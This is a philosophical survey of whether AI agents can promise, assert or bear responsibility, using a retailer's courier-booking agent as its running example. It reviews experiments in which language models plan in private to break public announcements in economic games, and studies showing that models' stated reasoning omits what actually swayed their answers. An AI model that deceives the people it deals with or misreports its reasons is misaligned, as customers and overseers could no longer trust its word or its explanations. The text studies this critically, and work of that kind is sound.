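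The customer can attribute a commitment to the retailer's agent simply by treating it as committed to delivering on Friday. Software can store that attribution as a social commitment with the agent as debtor, but neither her attitude nor the record shows that the agent undertook anything.

The retailer is an easier case. If it set up the agent to quote delivery dates, it undertook those commitments in advance, even though nobody there read the message. If the agent offered the 1,000 dollars without being set up to, the customer attributes to the retailer a commitment that nobody there chose to undertake. She may still get the money, as a passenger did from Air Canada after its chatbot misinformed him.

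Philosophers disagree about where this leaves the agent itself. Their views give different verdicts on the message that the part will arrive by Friday.

| View | Whose statement is it now? | What would make it the agent's own? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines speak as proxies | The retailer's | Nothing, since a machine cannot be accountable for it |
| Asserting requires exposure to sanctions | The retailer's, if anyone's | Being a system for which losing credibility is bad |
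| Users must treat the chatbot as committed | The agent's, if anyone's | A broader notion of responsibility |
| Machines do not keep score | Nobody's until people take it up | A place in a practice of mutual assessment |

### Speaking for the retailer

The proxy view, several of whose defenders Löhr quotes, develops Winograd and Flores's remark about designers. Philip Nickel argued in 2013 that people or companies are responsible for artificial speech, or that nobody is, and called it absurd to hold a computer system accountable for a promise. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argued in 2022 that language-generating systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them. The idea is familiar from ambassadors and recorded announcements, where one party produces the words and another takes responsibility for them.

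Green and Michel's choice of engineers does not suit the courier case. The engineers who built the language model have never heard of the retailer or the spare part. The retailer is a better candidate because it decided to let the agent talk to customers, but it is still a doubtful speaker of words it neither wrote nor foresaw. An ambassador who promised to give away a province without authorisation would not commit her government. A defender can reply that a company which lets an agent appear authorised has to accept the consequences. This is a sensible rule about who pays, but it explains less well how the company could have made a promise it never thought of.

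The proxy view also affects which promises are worthless. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in an agent's tools or software can carry out. A chatbot that runs only when the user sends a message makes an empty commitment if it writes "I will remind you tomorrow". A promise can be empty because the agent has no tool for the action, because it will not be running at the right time, or because somebody else would have to act and the agent cannot delegate to them. Even a feasible promise needs what the paper calls anchoring, which means that the agent calls a suitable tool before its turn ends.

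By this test, the Friday delivery is feasible if the agent can book a courier who might arrive in time. Even the cheap booking would anchor it, because the test checks only that the agent called the right kind of tool. The offer of 1,000 dollars is empty if the agent can neither pay nor ask a member of staff to pay. Checking for empty commitments helps an engineer catch messages that will mislead customers, but a promise that is empty in this sense can still bind someone. The retailer may owe the full 1,000 dollars. Similarly, a man who sells a car he doesn't own has promised what he can't deliver, but the buyer still has a claim against him.

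### Sanctions for saying what is false

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, state conditions that a machine would have to meet to assert something itself:

1. It must produce outputs with descriptive functions, which means, roughly, that the outputs have the job of getting the world right.
2. The agents with which it interacts must be able to sanction it.

A language model that has had only its initial training on large amounts of text fails the first condition, because that training rewards it for continuing a text in a likely way, whether or not the continuation is true. Developers often train models further to be correct or to stay close to their sources, and Butlin and Viebahn allow that this may give the models' outputs a descriptive function. But they argue that even these models fail the second condition.

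The second condition assumes that assertion is a social practice with norms. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) compares it to chess, which nobody can play unless the rules are in force. For Butlin and Viebahn, the norms of assertion are in force for a speaker only if others can sanction her for breaking them. In a passage that Löhr quotes, they say this requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that she be sensitive to their doing so, and that losing credibility be bad for her. They considered Google's language model LaMDA and DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. People could give these systems lower ratings and feed the ratings back to them, but Butlin and Viebahn held that nothing is good or bad for a system without interests of its own.

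An anonymous caller who warns the police about a bomb seems to be a counterexample to Butlin and Viebahn's account, because he asserts something although nobody can keep track of his credibility. They can answer that they require only the capacity to be sanctioned, which he has even if he escapes sanction this time.

Engineers can easily build the parts of a sanction that don't depend on interests. Suppose an online marketplace publishes a punctuality score for each retailer's agent, and engineers use the scores to make the agent's delivery forecasts more cautious. Customers then track the agent's credibility, and its forecasts respond to their opinion of it. But when the score falls, the retailer loses the orders. The sanction works because the retailer has something to lose, which supports the proxy view, at least for now.

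In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever expect philosophers to find such theories of assertion parochial because they were made with humans in mind. Several of these theories consist of a rule, such as that one must assert only what is true, or only what one knows. Cappelen and Dever predict that a more abstract notion of asserting could fit machines, but they do not develop it, partly because Cappelen doubts that assertion is a useful category. The requirement of truth is easy to extend to machines, since a delivery forecast is right or wrong whoever produced it. The obligation expressed by "must" is harder to extend, because an accurate thermometer conforms to the rule about truth without being obliged to.

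### Holding the chatbot to its word

Löhr thinks the proxy view fails for machines that keep learning after they are sold. He imagines Alexa 2.0, a household assistant that Amazon sells with a warning that it may need a year to adapt to its user. He accepts that some of its exchanges work by proxy. For example, if the user orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes her the apology.

But suppose she tells Alexa to turn on the oven at 6 pm, Alexa agrees, and she comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect, because making mistakes is part of how the product learns. Löhr argues that Amazon is responsible for the device but not for most of its individual utterances. The promise has been broken, and the only party the user could hold to it is a machine that seems unable to bear responsibility. He calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

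He considers this gap harder to dismiss than the one after a self-driving car crash. We can call a crash an accident and not look for a culprit, but it is hard to make sense of a promise that commits nobody. He also says that if the chatbot has not promised or stated anything, we have no other words for what it does.

The fact that Alexa is still learning seems a weak excuse for Amazon. A retailer that lets a trainee quote delivery dates has to stand by them, and it cannot send disappointed customers to complain to the trainee. Amazon could warn users not to rely on anything Alexa says during its first year, but they would then have little reason to treat its agreement about the oven as a promise.

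Löhr's claim that we can't help describing chatbots as committed also proves less than he needs. Drivers say that their satnav lied to them without thinking that it owed them the truth. The philosopher Fintan Mallory suggests instead that such talk is a kind of make-believe, in which users play along with a character. This fits a companion app better than the courier case. A customer who pays for a part and arranges her week around its arrival is not pretending, and somebody ought to be answerable to her for the delivery date. Since the retailer invited her to rely on that date, it can be the answerable party on the proxy view. The gap that Löhr describes therefore remains plausible mainly where no company invited the reliance.

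### A speaker that keeps no score

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses Brandom's account to deny that language models have any standing as speakers. He argues that in a conversation with a language model, only people enforce what counts as correct, only people are accountable, and the practical significance of the output depends entirely on what people do with it. In Brandom's account, speakers keep score on one another, but a language model keeps no score, even though people include its words in theirs.

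Fenoglio says that whether a machine can promise or assert does not depend on how capable it is. Researchers have found that some models can describe tendencies they acquired in training, and can sometimes report on their own internal states, though unreliably. He treats these findings as facts about causes. In his view, a speaker can undertake a commitment only if it has a position in a practice where others can challenge what it says, sanction it, and withdraw its entitlements in a way that leaves it worse off. No behavioural test could show that a system has such a position.

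Machines may keep score in some sense. The retailer's agent could detect that the customer gave one address on Monday and another on Tuesday, ask her which is right, and take no action until she answers. Programs that follow commitment protocols record who owes what to whom. Fenoglio would say that the agent only processes data, and that a person must decide whether its objection has any authority. But if the agent did track her commitments and challenge her when she broke them, the difference between it and a person would be whether people took its challenges seriously, which they could start doing.

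Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position, so the exclusion may not be permanent. This raises the question of who ought to be included. Under the old English common law, a married woman generally could not make a contract in her own name. Wives nevertheless made promises every day, and a good objection to the rule was that they understood what they were promising and could keep their word. If standing depended only on what a community recognised, this objection would have had no basis. A community deciding whether to recognise machines would likewise need to know what they can do, so capacities can't be as irrelevant as Fenoglio suggests.

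### Whose word the customer relies on

If machines can't stand behind what they say, their users have a practical problem. Sparrow and Flenady set it out in an argument that begins with Brandom:

1. To assert something is to act, and the speaker becomes responsible for justifying the claim.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
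4. So their outputs do not by themselves give anyone a reason to believe or do anything.

They call the result a testimony gap. They defend the second premise by arguing that we can speak of remorse or punishment only where faces, voices and bodies let us tell real feeling from pretence, and that nobody would know what it meant for something like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. They admit that this is controversial, but say that any other reason for denying machines responsibility would support the premise just as well.

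Brandom's example of a trained parrot illustrates what they think is missing. The parrot reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things, so we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a light sensor. A person who says the same words also commits herself to the thing being coloured and not green, and we can use her claim as a premise in our own reasoning.

According to Sparrow and Flenady, users actually rely on a human being who vouches for the machine. In the courier case this might be a manager who has compared the agent's forecasts with actual deliveries and has a record of sound judgement. She need not understand how the model works. If a forecast proves wrong, "the machine said so" may help to excuse her, but it does not justify the claim she vouched for. The wider community decides who is qualified to vouch, and it can change its mind. It may also need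 to consider more than accuracy. When police rely on software to justify arrests in a minority neighbourhood they have long over-policed, a technician's assurance that the software works reliably does not settle whether they should use it.

The fourth step of the argument seems too strong. If 98 of the agent's last 100 delivery dates proved right, the next date is some evidence for anyone who knows the record. Sparrow and Flenady allow much the same for the parrot. They could reply that the customer doesn't know the record and has to take it from the retailer or from other buyers, who are people. This is usually true, and it makes the agent more like a thermometer than a witness, but its dates are still worth consulting, as a thermometer's readings are.

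The comparison with a parrot has also weakened. Sparrow and Flenady noted that ChatGPT can generate the statement that red things are coloured and not green, but answered that it could not stop at a red light or be held responsible for failing to stop. LLM agents can now act on some of what they write, as when the retailer's agent writes that it will book a courier and then books one. Their point about responsibility still applies, but it only repeats their second premise. Anyone who accepts List's case that a machine could be responsible has no reason to accept a permanent testimony gap.

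The 1,000-dollar offer is itself a way of vouching. The retailer makes 200 dollars on the order if it uses the cheaper courier, so the offer is profitable on average only if the risk of lateness is below 20%. If a manager approved the offer to make money, the customer can infer that someone who knew the business thought the risk was lower than that. If the agent invented the offer, she can infer nothing about what anyone at the retailer believed, even if she has a good claim to the money.

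### Taking responsibility by declaring it

A person can vouch for something just by saying so. Kiener asks whether people can take responsibility for harm in the same way. He compares this with consent. An operation would wrong a patient who hadn't permitted it, but he can permit it simply by communicating that he does. Philosophers call this kind of ability a normative power. If people had a similar power to take responsibility, someone could close a responsibility gap at will by saying "I take responsibility for what this machine does."

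Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed something like this for autonomous weapons in 2015. A senior commander would accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever the weapons did, as a condition of holding her post. They called this "blank check" responsibility. To support the idea, they noted that patients who consent to treatment take on some responsibility for its risks, and that people acquire new duties when they accept a job.

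Kiener rejects the proposal because blame requires fault. If the commander was careless, she is already to blame and her declaration adds nothing. If she took every care, a declaration can't make blame fitting, just as announcing that he deserves hatred doesn't make a man deserve it.

Champagne and Tonkens could appeal to strict liability offences in criminal law. Kiener replies that most such offences are minor and carry little stigma, unlike killing people who were trying to surrender. The commander also couldn't foresee what she was accepting when she took the post. It would be fairer to let her decide case by case whether to accept responsibility, but the responsibility gap would remain whenever she declined.

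His own answer is that people can, by declaration, make themselves answerable for harm a machine causes, but not blameworthy for it. The declaration can come before or after the harm. He concedes that this power may have limited effect.

Suppose the retailer's new owner, who had no part in setting up the agent, writes to the customer to say she will answer for the late delivery. On Kiener's view, the customer may then demand an explanation from her specifically, and she can no longer reply that it all happened before her time. Writing the letter does not make her careless. If the agent's records don't show why it booked the cheaper courier, she will owe an explanation she can't fully give, and the customer may still be disappointed. The retailer needs no special power to make itself liable for the money, since it can promise to pay.

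The agent could also write "I take full responsibility for the delay". On the proxy view, the retailer has made itself answerable if it allows the agent to send such messages. The sentence could not make the agent answerable unless the agent could already perform speech acts of its own, so a machine cannot acquire the standing of a speaker by claiming to have it.

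## Experiments on whether language models keep commitments and answer for what they do

An engineer can check whether the retailer's agent does what it announces, even if nobody can hold it to its word. One group of researchers published two studies of this question, in April and July 2026. Both used games in which players announce an action in public and then choose one in private.

### Announcements that the experimenters wrote

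Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six standard games for three to five players. In one game, each fisherman takes up to five fish from a lake, and everybody gets nothing if the catch averages more than three fish per person. In another, each player has five tokens and can put some of them into a common pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. The prompt contained the rules, an instruction to maximise the model's own payout, and a list of what the model and the other players had announced they would do. The model could then depart from its announcement without penalty.

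On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Shi and colleagues also sorted the departures by their effects, assuming the other players did as they had announced.

| Effect on the model's own payoff | Effect on the group | How often models departed in this way when they could |
|---|---|---|
| Better | No worse | 72.9% |
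| Better | Worse | 38.4% |
| No better | Better | 27.7% |
| No better | No better | 19.3% |

The first row includes departures that hardly anyone would call lies. Suppose the prompt says that the model announced it would take two fish and that two other fishermen each announced four. If they all keep their word, they take ten fish, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. If the model takes one fish instead, it saves the lake and earns 1. Shi and colleagues count this as breaking a promise, though the other fishermen would probably welcome it.

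A more serious problem is that the experimenters wrote the announcements. In the prompt, they told the model that it had publicly announced two fish when it had announced nothing. People don't seem to feel bound by promises that somebody else made. In an experiment published in 2008, the economist Christoph Vanberg gave some players a new partner after they had made their promises. Players often kept their own promises, but they were about as generous to a new partner who had received a promise from someone else as to one who had received none.

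Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model faced the same situations. They argue that a model which breaks assigned announcements would probably break its own too. Vanberg's result suggests that this inference would be unreliable for people, and it needs separate evidence for models.

The 56.6% also needs a baseline. Payoffs in these games depend only on what the players do, so a model trying to maximise its payout has no reason to look at its own announcement. The scenarios used every possible announcement equally often, so a player who ignored its own would depart from it half the time in the three games with two options and five-sixths of the time in the three games with six. That averages 67%, which was GPT-5-mini's rate. The average for all nine models was only ten points lower, so much of what looks like promise-breaking may be models ignoring a line in the prompt.

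To find out whether the models recognised that they were breaking promises, Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the explanations for 20,428 departures from announced actions. They conclude that most of the promise-breaking happened without any sign of awareness in the text, but their counts support a weaker claim. About half of the explanations never mentioned the announcement, with a range from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. For five of the nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most explanations acknowledged the change at least implicitly. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could leave out the announcement because it did not affect the payout.

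### Ten rounds of planning, announcing and acting

In the July study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models write their own announcements. Five agents played each of the same six games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do and what it would announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn and chose their actions. After seeing the results, each agent scored the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and its scores went into its prompt for the next round.

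The table gives the share of their announcements that agents departed from when all five ran on the same model. The figures in brackets are the share of those departures that were already in the agent's private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| Going to a bar that is fun only when it is less than half full | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
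| Fishing in a shared lake | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteering for a job that somebody has to do | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Paying into a common pool | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Working on a project that pays by the lowest effort | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

The rates ranged from 0% for Claude to 98.6% for Llama. Each model also varied widely from game to game, so none has a single rate of honesty.

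Claude's perfect record comes from a game in which keeping its word gave it the highest payoff. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives 3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 2 times their own effort. All five Claude agents announced 5 and chose 5, so each received 5. An agent that chose 4 instead would have received 4. The game therefore doesn't show what Claude would do if keeping a promise lowered its payoff.

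Across the whole table, about four in five departures followed the private plan. A person who plans to say one thing and do another, and then does so, has usually lied. But the agents were told to maximise their payout, and they were asked separately what they would do and what they would announce, which hints that the answers might differ. They may have treated their announcements like bluffs in poker, which don't break a player's word because all the players know the rules. This is not very reassuring for the retailer's customers, since a retailer might well tell its agent to maximise profit, and the customers don't know that its announcements may be bluffs.

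### Diners who announced the selfish option

The restaurant game shows that the rate of departures reveals little by itself. Five diners agree to split the bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 units of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap dish gives 5 and costs 2. Each diner ends up with 5 − 2 = 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 10 − 8 = 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

However, each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order. It gives her 5 more units of enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, of which she pays a fifth, so she gains 5 − 1.20 = 3.80.

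| Five agents running on | What they usually announced | What they usually ordered | Departures | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Cheap | Expensive | 96.7% | 2.00 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Expensive | Cheap | 98.4% | 2.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cheap in the first round, then mostly expensive | Expensive | 26.7% | 2.00 |

The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cooperative order and then placed the selfish one, whereas the Llama agents announced the selfish order and placed the cooperative one, the cheap dish. The Llama agents departed from their announcements slightly more often, yet each earned about 3 per round instead of 2. The trust scale measured whether an agent would follow through on its announcement, so the Llama agents gave one another an average score of 1.07 out of 5 even though nearly all of them were ordering the cheap dish.

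The Llama agents had little reason to complain when one of them announced it would run up the shared bill and then didn't, because the others gained. John Searle pointed out that a promise offers something the hearer wants, whereas a threat does not, so such an announcement is closer to a threat. In Singh's terms, the agents made false forecasts but broke no practical commitment to anyone.

In the first round, the Claude agents all announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. In the second round, they departed from their announcements 6% of the time, down from 100%, because they had stopped announcing the cheap dish. They still ordered the expensive one, so their average payoff stayed at 2.00. The GPT-5.2 agents did much the same in the common-pool game. Their rate of departures fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last, by which time they were announcing that they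 would contribute almost nothing and doing so.

The best evidence of promise-keeping comes from Claude in the common-pool game. Over the ten rounds, departures from announced contributions fell from 100% to 8%, while the average contribution rose from zero to about two tokens. Each contributed token returned only 0.30 to the agent that gave it, so the agents gave up about 1.50 per round to keep their word. They may, however, have done so to protect their trust scores.

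Shi and colleagues also tested groups that mixed models. When a single Llama agent dined with four Claude agents and announced first, it earned 0.02 per round and the Claude agents earned 2.62. With four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37. Shi and colleagues explain that Llama seems to treat other agents' announcements as binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs.

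The paper's own figures make this explanation doubtful. The single Llama agent's orders matched the majority's announcements only 52% to 59% of the time, which is not much better than chance in a game with two options. The agent may just order the cheap dish often, whatever anyone announces, as the all-Llama groups did. Llama agents also don't always lose, since two of them dining with three GPT-5.2 agents earned 4.38 each, while the GPT-5.2 agents earned about 1.53.

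### Whether there was a commitment to break

When an agent departs from a costless, non-binding announcement, it may have broken a commitment, or it may never have made one. With people we can often tell which, because "I'll have the soup" only states an intention, whereas "I promise to have the soup, so you can budget for it" creates an obligation. Neither study distinguished between these two kinds of statement.

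A better experiment would vary the fine for breaking an announcement. In the restaurant game, a fine of more than 3.80 would make it profitable to keep a promise to order the cheap dish. An agent that kept its promises only under such a fine would be responding to the fine, like a retailer that uses the safer courier because of a penalty. If it also kept them when the fine was 1 or zero, that would look more like commitment. On Fleig-Goldstein's account, the smallest temptation that made it break a promise would indicate how strong the commitment was.

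Both 2026 studies leave penalties for broken announcements to future work. Other researchers have tested language models with penalties and repeated play, but have mostly measured cooperation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let models join a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another. Some models kept contributing to the common pool, while OpenAI's o1 reasoning models tended to free-ride. According to Shi and colleagues, the 2026 benchmark *CoopEval* found that repeated play encourages cooperation less when the other players keep changing, as they do for a retailer whose customers mostly buy once.

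The trust scores in the July study are a mild form of reputation, and their effect was uneven. GPT-5.2 agents in the restaurant game rated one another between 1 and 1.2 for most of the experiment and kept breaking nearly all their announcements. A low score did them little harm, because they would have gained by ordering the expensive dish whether or not anyone believed them.

Binding contracts have a different drawback as a test, because agents that can't break a contract give no evidence about whether they would keep one. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, let agents trained by reinforcement learning agree to transfer rewards to one another under set conditions. They proved that, with a rich enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium in a broad class of games is best for the group. But these agents were not language models, and they could not back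 out of a contract because software carried out the transfers.

### Thinking of an object

To keep a commitment, an agent also needs something that lasts from when it commits until it acts, as the theories of persistent goals assumed. A simple test of this is the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions.

Shanahan and colleagues (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a language model playing twenty questions settles on an object only when it has to reveal one, whereas a person picks an object at the start and sticks to it. Until the reveal, many objects fit the model's answers, and each new answer rules some of them out. If the user goes back and asks for the reveal again, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes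 a classroom version in which the same questions and answers could lead to a lamp or a car. Teachers who watched it asked how the model had picked its object at the beginning.

Consistent answers therefore don't show that the model has an object in mind. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) includes a version in which the model picks a secret word from a list and loses if it contradicts itself. A model could win every time without picking a word, as long as its answers always left at least one word possible.

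In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model ten numbers, or ten things of various kinds, and told it to choose one secretly. After each question in the game that followed, they checked the choice directly by copying the conversation and asking in the copy which item the model had chosen. The original conversation continued without this extra question.

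Luo and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Seed-1.6, DeepSeek-v3.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the chosen item changed at least once in 94% to 100% of games. GPT-4o never openly contradicted itself, yet its item changed on 43% of turns when it was a number and 23% when it was a thing. Random sampling doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o was set to give its most probable answer every time. Extra reasoning didn't eliminate the changes. Special training reduced them in a smaller model from 37% of turns to about 14%, but the item still changed at least once in 95% of its games.

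If a person's object kept changing, we would conclude that she was cheating or had forgotten it, but a model may never have chosen one. Consistent answers are also weaker evidence that a model chose an object. A person who names the same object every time we ask probably had it in mind all along, whereas a model might be guessing it anew each time from the same conversation.

The models that Luo and colleagues tested are no longer the latest, and the design of language models doesn't rule out a hidden choice. When a model writes a new word, it can draw on internal states it computed for earlier words. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, found evidence that such states can represent an object the model isn't writing about. They told models that produce both text and images to think about an object while copying out an unrelated sentence, then fed the internal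 state at one of the copied words into the model's own image generator.

When one model was told to think about a bicycle, its state at the word "the" produced a picture of a bicycle in all three attempts. Under a different instruction, it produced no pictures of a bicycle. So a model can keep an object in its state through a sentence that doesn't mention it. But the instruction named the bicycle and the test covered a single reply, whereas a player of twenty questions has to choose its own object and keep it for the whole game.

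A simple remedy is to let the model write its choice down. Luo and colleagues found that models lose track of their secret unless it appears in the conversation. The July study gave its agents a similar aid by repeating each agent's private plan in the prompt just before it acted. On average, actions matched plans in about 86% of cases, but GPT-5.2's matched in only 54% of cases in the volunteering game, where tossing a coin would have given 50%.

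The retailer's agent could likewise record that it intends to book the safer courier. Its intention would then depend on a line in a file. If somebody changed the line overnight, the agent might well book the cheaper courier the next morning without noticing the change. People rely on diaries too, but a shipping manager who found the wrong courier in her diary might remember choosing the other one.

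### Stated reasons and actual reasons

An agent is answerable in Shoemaker's sense only if it can give the reasons on which it acted. Researchers test whether models can do this by adding something to a prompt that sways the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample questions in which the first option was always correct. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions, but the arguments they gave for their choices almost never mentioned the pattern.

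Models that reason at length before answering do better, but they still often fail to mention what changed their answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

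Models could easily use these hints without writing out any steps. The evaluation organisation METR reported in 2025 that when a clue was too complicated for a model to use without writing out the steps, the written reasoning nearly always revealed that the model had used it. If this holds generally, an agent's notes are better evidence about a difficult calculation than about a quick preference for the lower price.

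A model can also misdescribe how it reached a correct answer. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described adding the units and carrying the one.

In one example from the April study's fishing game, Qwen3-30B's recorded choice was five fish, although it had supposedly announced none. The explanation printed beside this choice was that keeping the commitment and catching nothing is best. The recorded choice was the most common of five attempts, so the explanation may come from an attempt in which the model chose differently. Either way, nobody could use it to find out why the model took five fish.

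When a person's explanation leaves out the real reason for her decision, she is either lying or mistaken about herself. Either way, she has misreported a decision that she did make. A model's explanation may not be an attempt to report anything, because the model can produce it the way it names an object at the end of twenty questions, by generating something that fits the text so far. The explanation may still be true. But fluency, which is weak evidence that a witness is right, is almost no evidence here, since the models in these experiments were just as fluent when they were wrong.

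Rerunning the booking can show whether a penalty influenced the retailer's agent, and it can also test the agent's explanation for its choice. Suppose the agent's explanation is that it chose the cheaper courier because the customer was in no hurry. If it still chooses that courier when the booking is rerun with a customer who needs the part urgently, the lack of hurry was probably not its reason. Researchers can't run this test on a human shipping manager, because they can't return a person to the same situation repeatedly.

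### Giving up points to avoid a penalty

Biologists look for trade-offs to test whether an animal's response to harm is more than a reflex. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were less likely to leave shells from a species they preferred, which suggests they were weighing the shock against the value of the shell.

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* They asked models to score as many points as possible in a simple game, but told them that the highest-scoring option also brought pain. The pain was stipulated, meaning it existed only as a statement in the prompt, and the researchers varied its stated intensity. In other versions, a lower-scoring option brought stipulated pleasure.

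Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each showed at least one trade-off, giving up points in most responses once the stated pain or pleasure passed a threshold. Llama 3.1 405B showed only some graded sensitivity to the stated intensity. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at any intensity, so they did not trade it against points.

If a person gives up money to avoid an electric shock, we learn that she minds the shock, and roughly how much. The same inference is much weaker for a model, because it receives no shock and the points it gives up are only words in the prompt. Models learned from human writing, in which people seldom choose agony for a few points, so a model that writes a plausible continuation of such text will avoid severe "pain" whether or not anything matters to it.

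A useful control would replace "pain" with an invented word and state only that higher numbers are worse. If the models gave up just as many points to avoid it, they would be responding to the instructions about what to avoid, and the word "pain" would have no effect on their choices. If they gave up more points to avoid "pain", the difference could still come from what people write about pain.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, relied less on stipulated feelings. They let models move around a virtual environment, compared the models' choices with their stated preferences, and tested how costs and rewards changed their behaviour. Choices and stated preferences often agreed, though more strongly for some models than for others. Small changes to the prompts shifted the models' answers to a questionnaire about wellbeing.

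On assumed risk, these experiments mainly show that a model can weigh a described loss against a described gain, as the retailer's agent should have done with the 1,000 dollars. To test exposure to an actual loss, researchers would have to take away something the agent could use, such as part of its remaining computing time. Even then, an agent that gave up points to keep the time might do so only to earn more points later.

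## Experiments on how people blame machines

People may want to penalise a machine even if no penalty can matter to it. Psychologists have studied this mainly by asking participants to read vignettes, which are short stories about a harm, and rate how responsible each party is.

### Why people's reactions matter

These ratings are some evidence about whether machines can be responsible if reactive attitudes constitute responsibility, as Strawson's followers think. But if responsibility depends only on control and knowledge, the ratings show only what people believe or how they tend to react.

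In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) argues that our wish for retribution after a robot causes harm cannot justify punishing anyone when there is no clear candidate for blame. He thinks we should take responsibility for such intuitions, much as we should for implicit biases.

The studies are useful even if he is right. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) points out that blaming machines could gain moral and legal significance if enough people did it, even if they were all mistaken. Da Silva's definition of a responsibility gap also depends on people's robust intuitions, so somebody has to find out what they are. Philosophers have often guessed at these intuitions. Robert Sparrow wrote in 2007 that we "typically baulk" at the idea that a robot could be morally responsible for a death. John Danaher warned in 2016 of a "retribution gap", in which people want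 to punish somebody but nobody deserves it.

### A war crime in three countries

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) tested these guesses with a story based on one of Sparrow's examples. General Smith sends a combat aircraft to attack a metal factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". After exclusions there were 103 participants in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. They rated on seven-point scales how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, causally and morally.

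Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong whoever flew the aircraft, but they divided the moral responsibility differently. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, which is measured in standard deviations. A value of 0.5 is usually considered medium and 0.8 large.

| Country | Extra responsibility for the pilot if human | Extra responsibility for the general if he sent the AI |
|---|---|---|
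| United States | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 1.22 | 0.73 |

The first difference looks twice as large in Germany as in the United States, but the variation between countries fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.088). The AI pilot's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany. In Japan it was statistically indistinguishable from the midpoint, which is still far from a refusal to blame the AI.

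The average for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions, so the general seems to have picked up much of the responsibility that the AI pilot did not get. (At one point Kneer and Christen write that people partly excuse commanders who work with autonomous systems, but their results show the reverse.)

However, participants read that EMEX2 could take its own decisions, which is much of what sceptics deny about real machines. They could accept this for the sake of the story and hold EMEX2 responsible without blaming any existing aircraft. The experiment is good evidence that people can make sense of the idea of a responsible machine, but weaker evidence about how they would treat the machines they know.

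### Autonomy, minds and advice

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story closer to present-day LLM agents, in which somebody loses money because an AI or a person hacks bank accounts. They varied who chose the goal and who chose the means, and swapped the roles of human and AI. Between 52 and 82 people from Britain and the United States read each version and rated how much each party was to blame from 0 to 100. The last column shows the average gap between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of that gap.

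| What happens | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user tells the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| A user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |
| The AI tells a person to hack accounts | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |
| The AI tells a person to make money, and the person chooses hacking | 94 | 26 | 1.80 |

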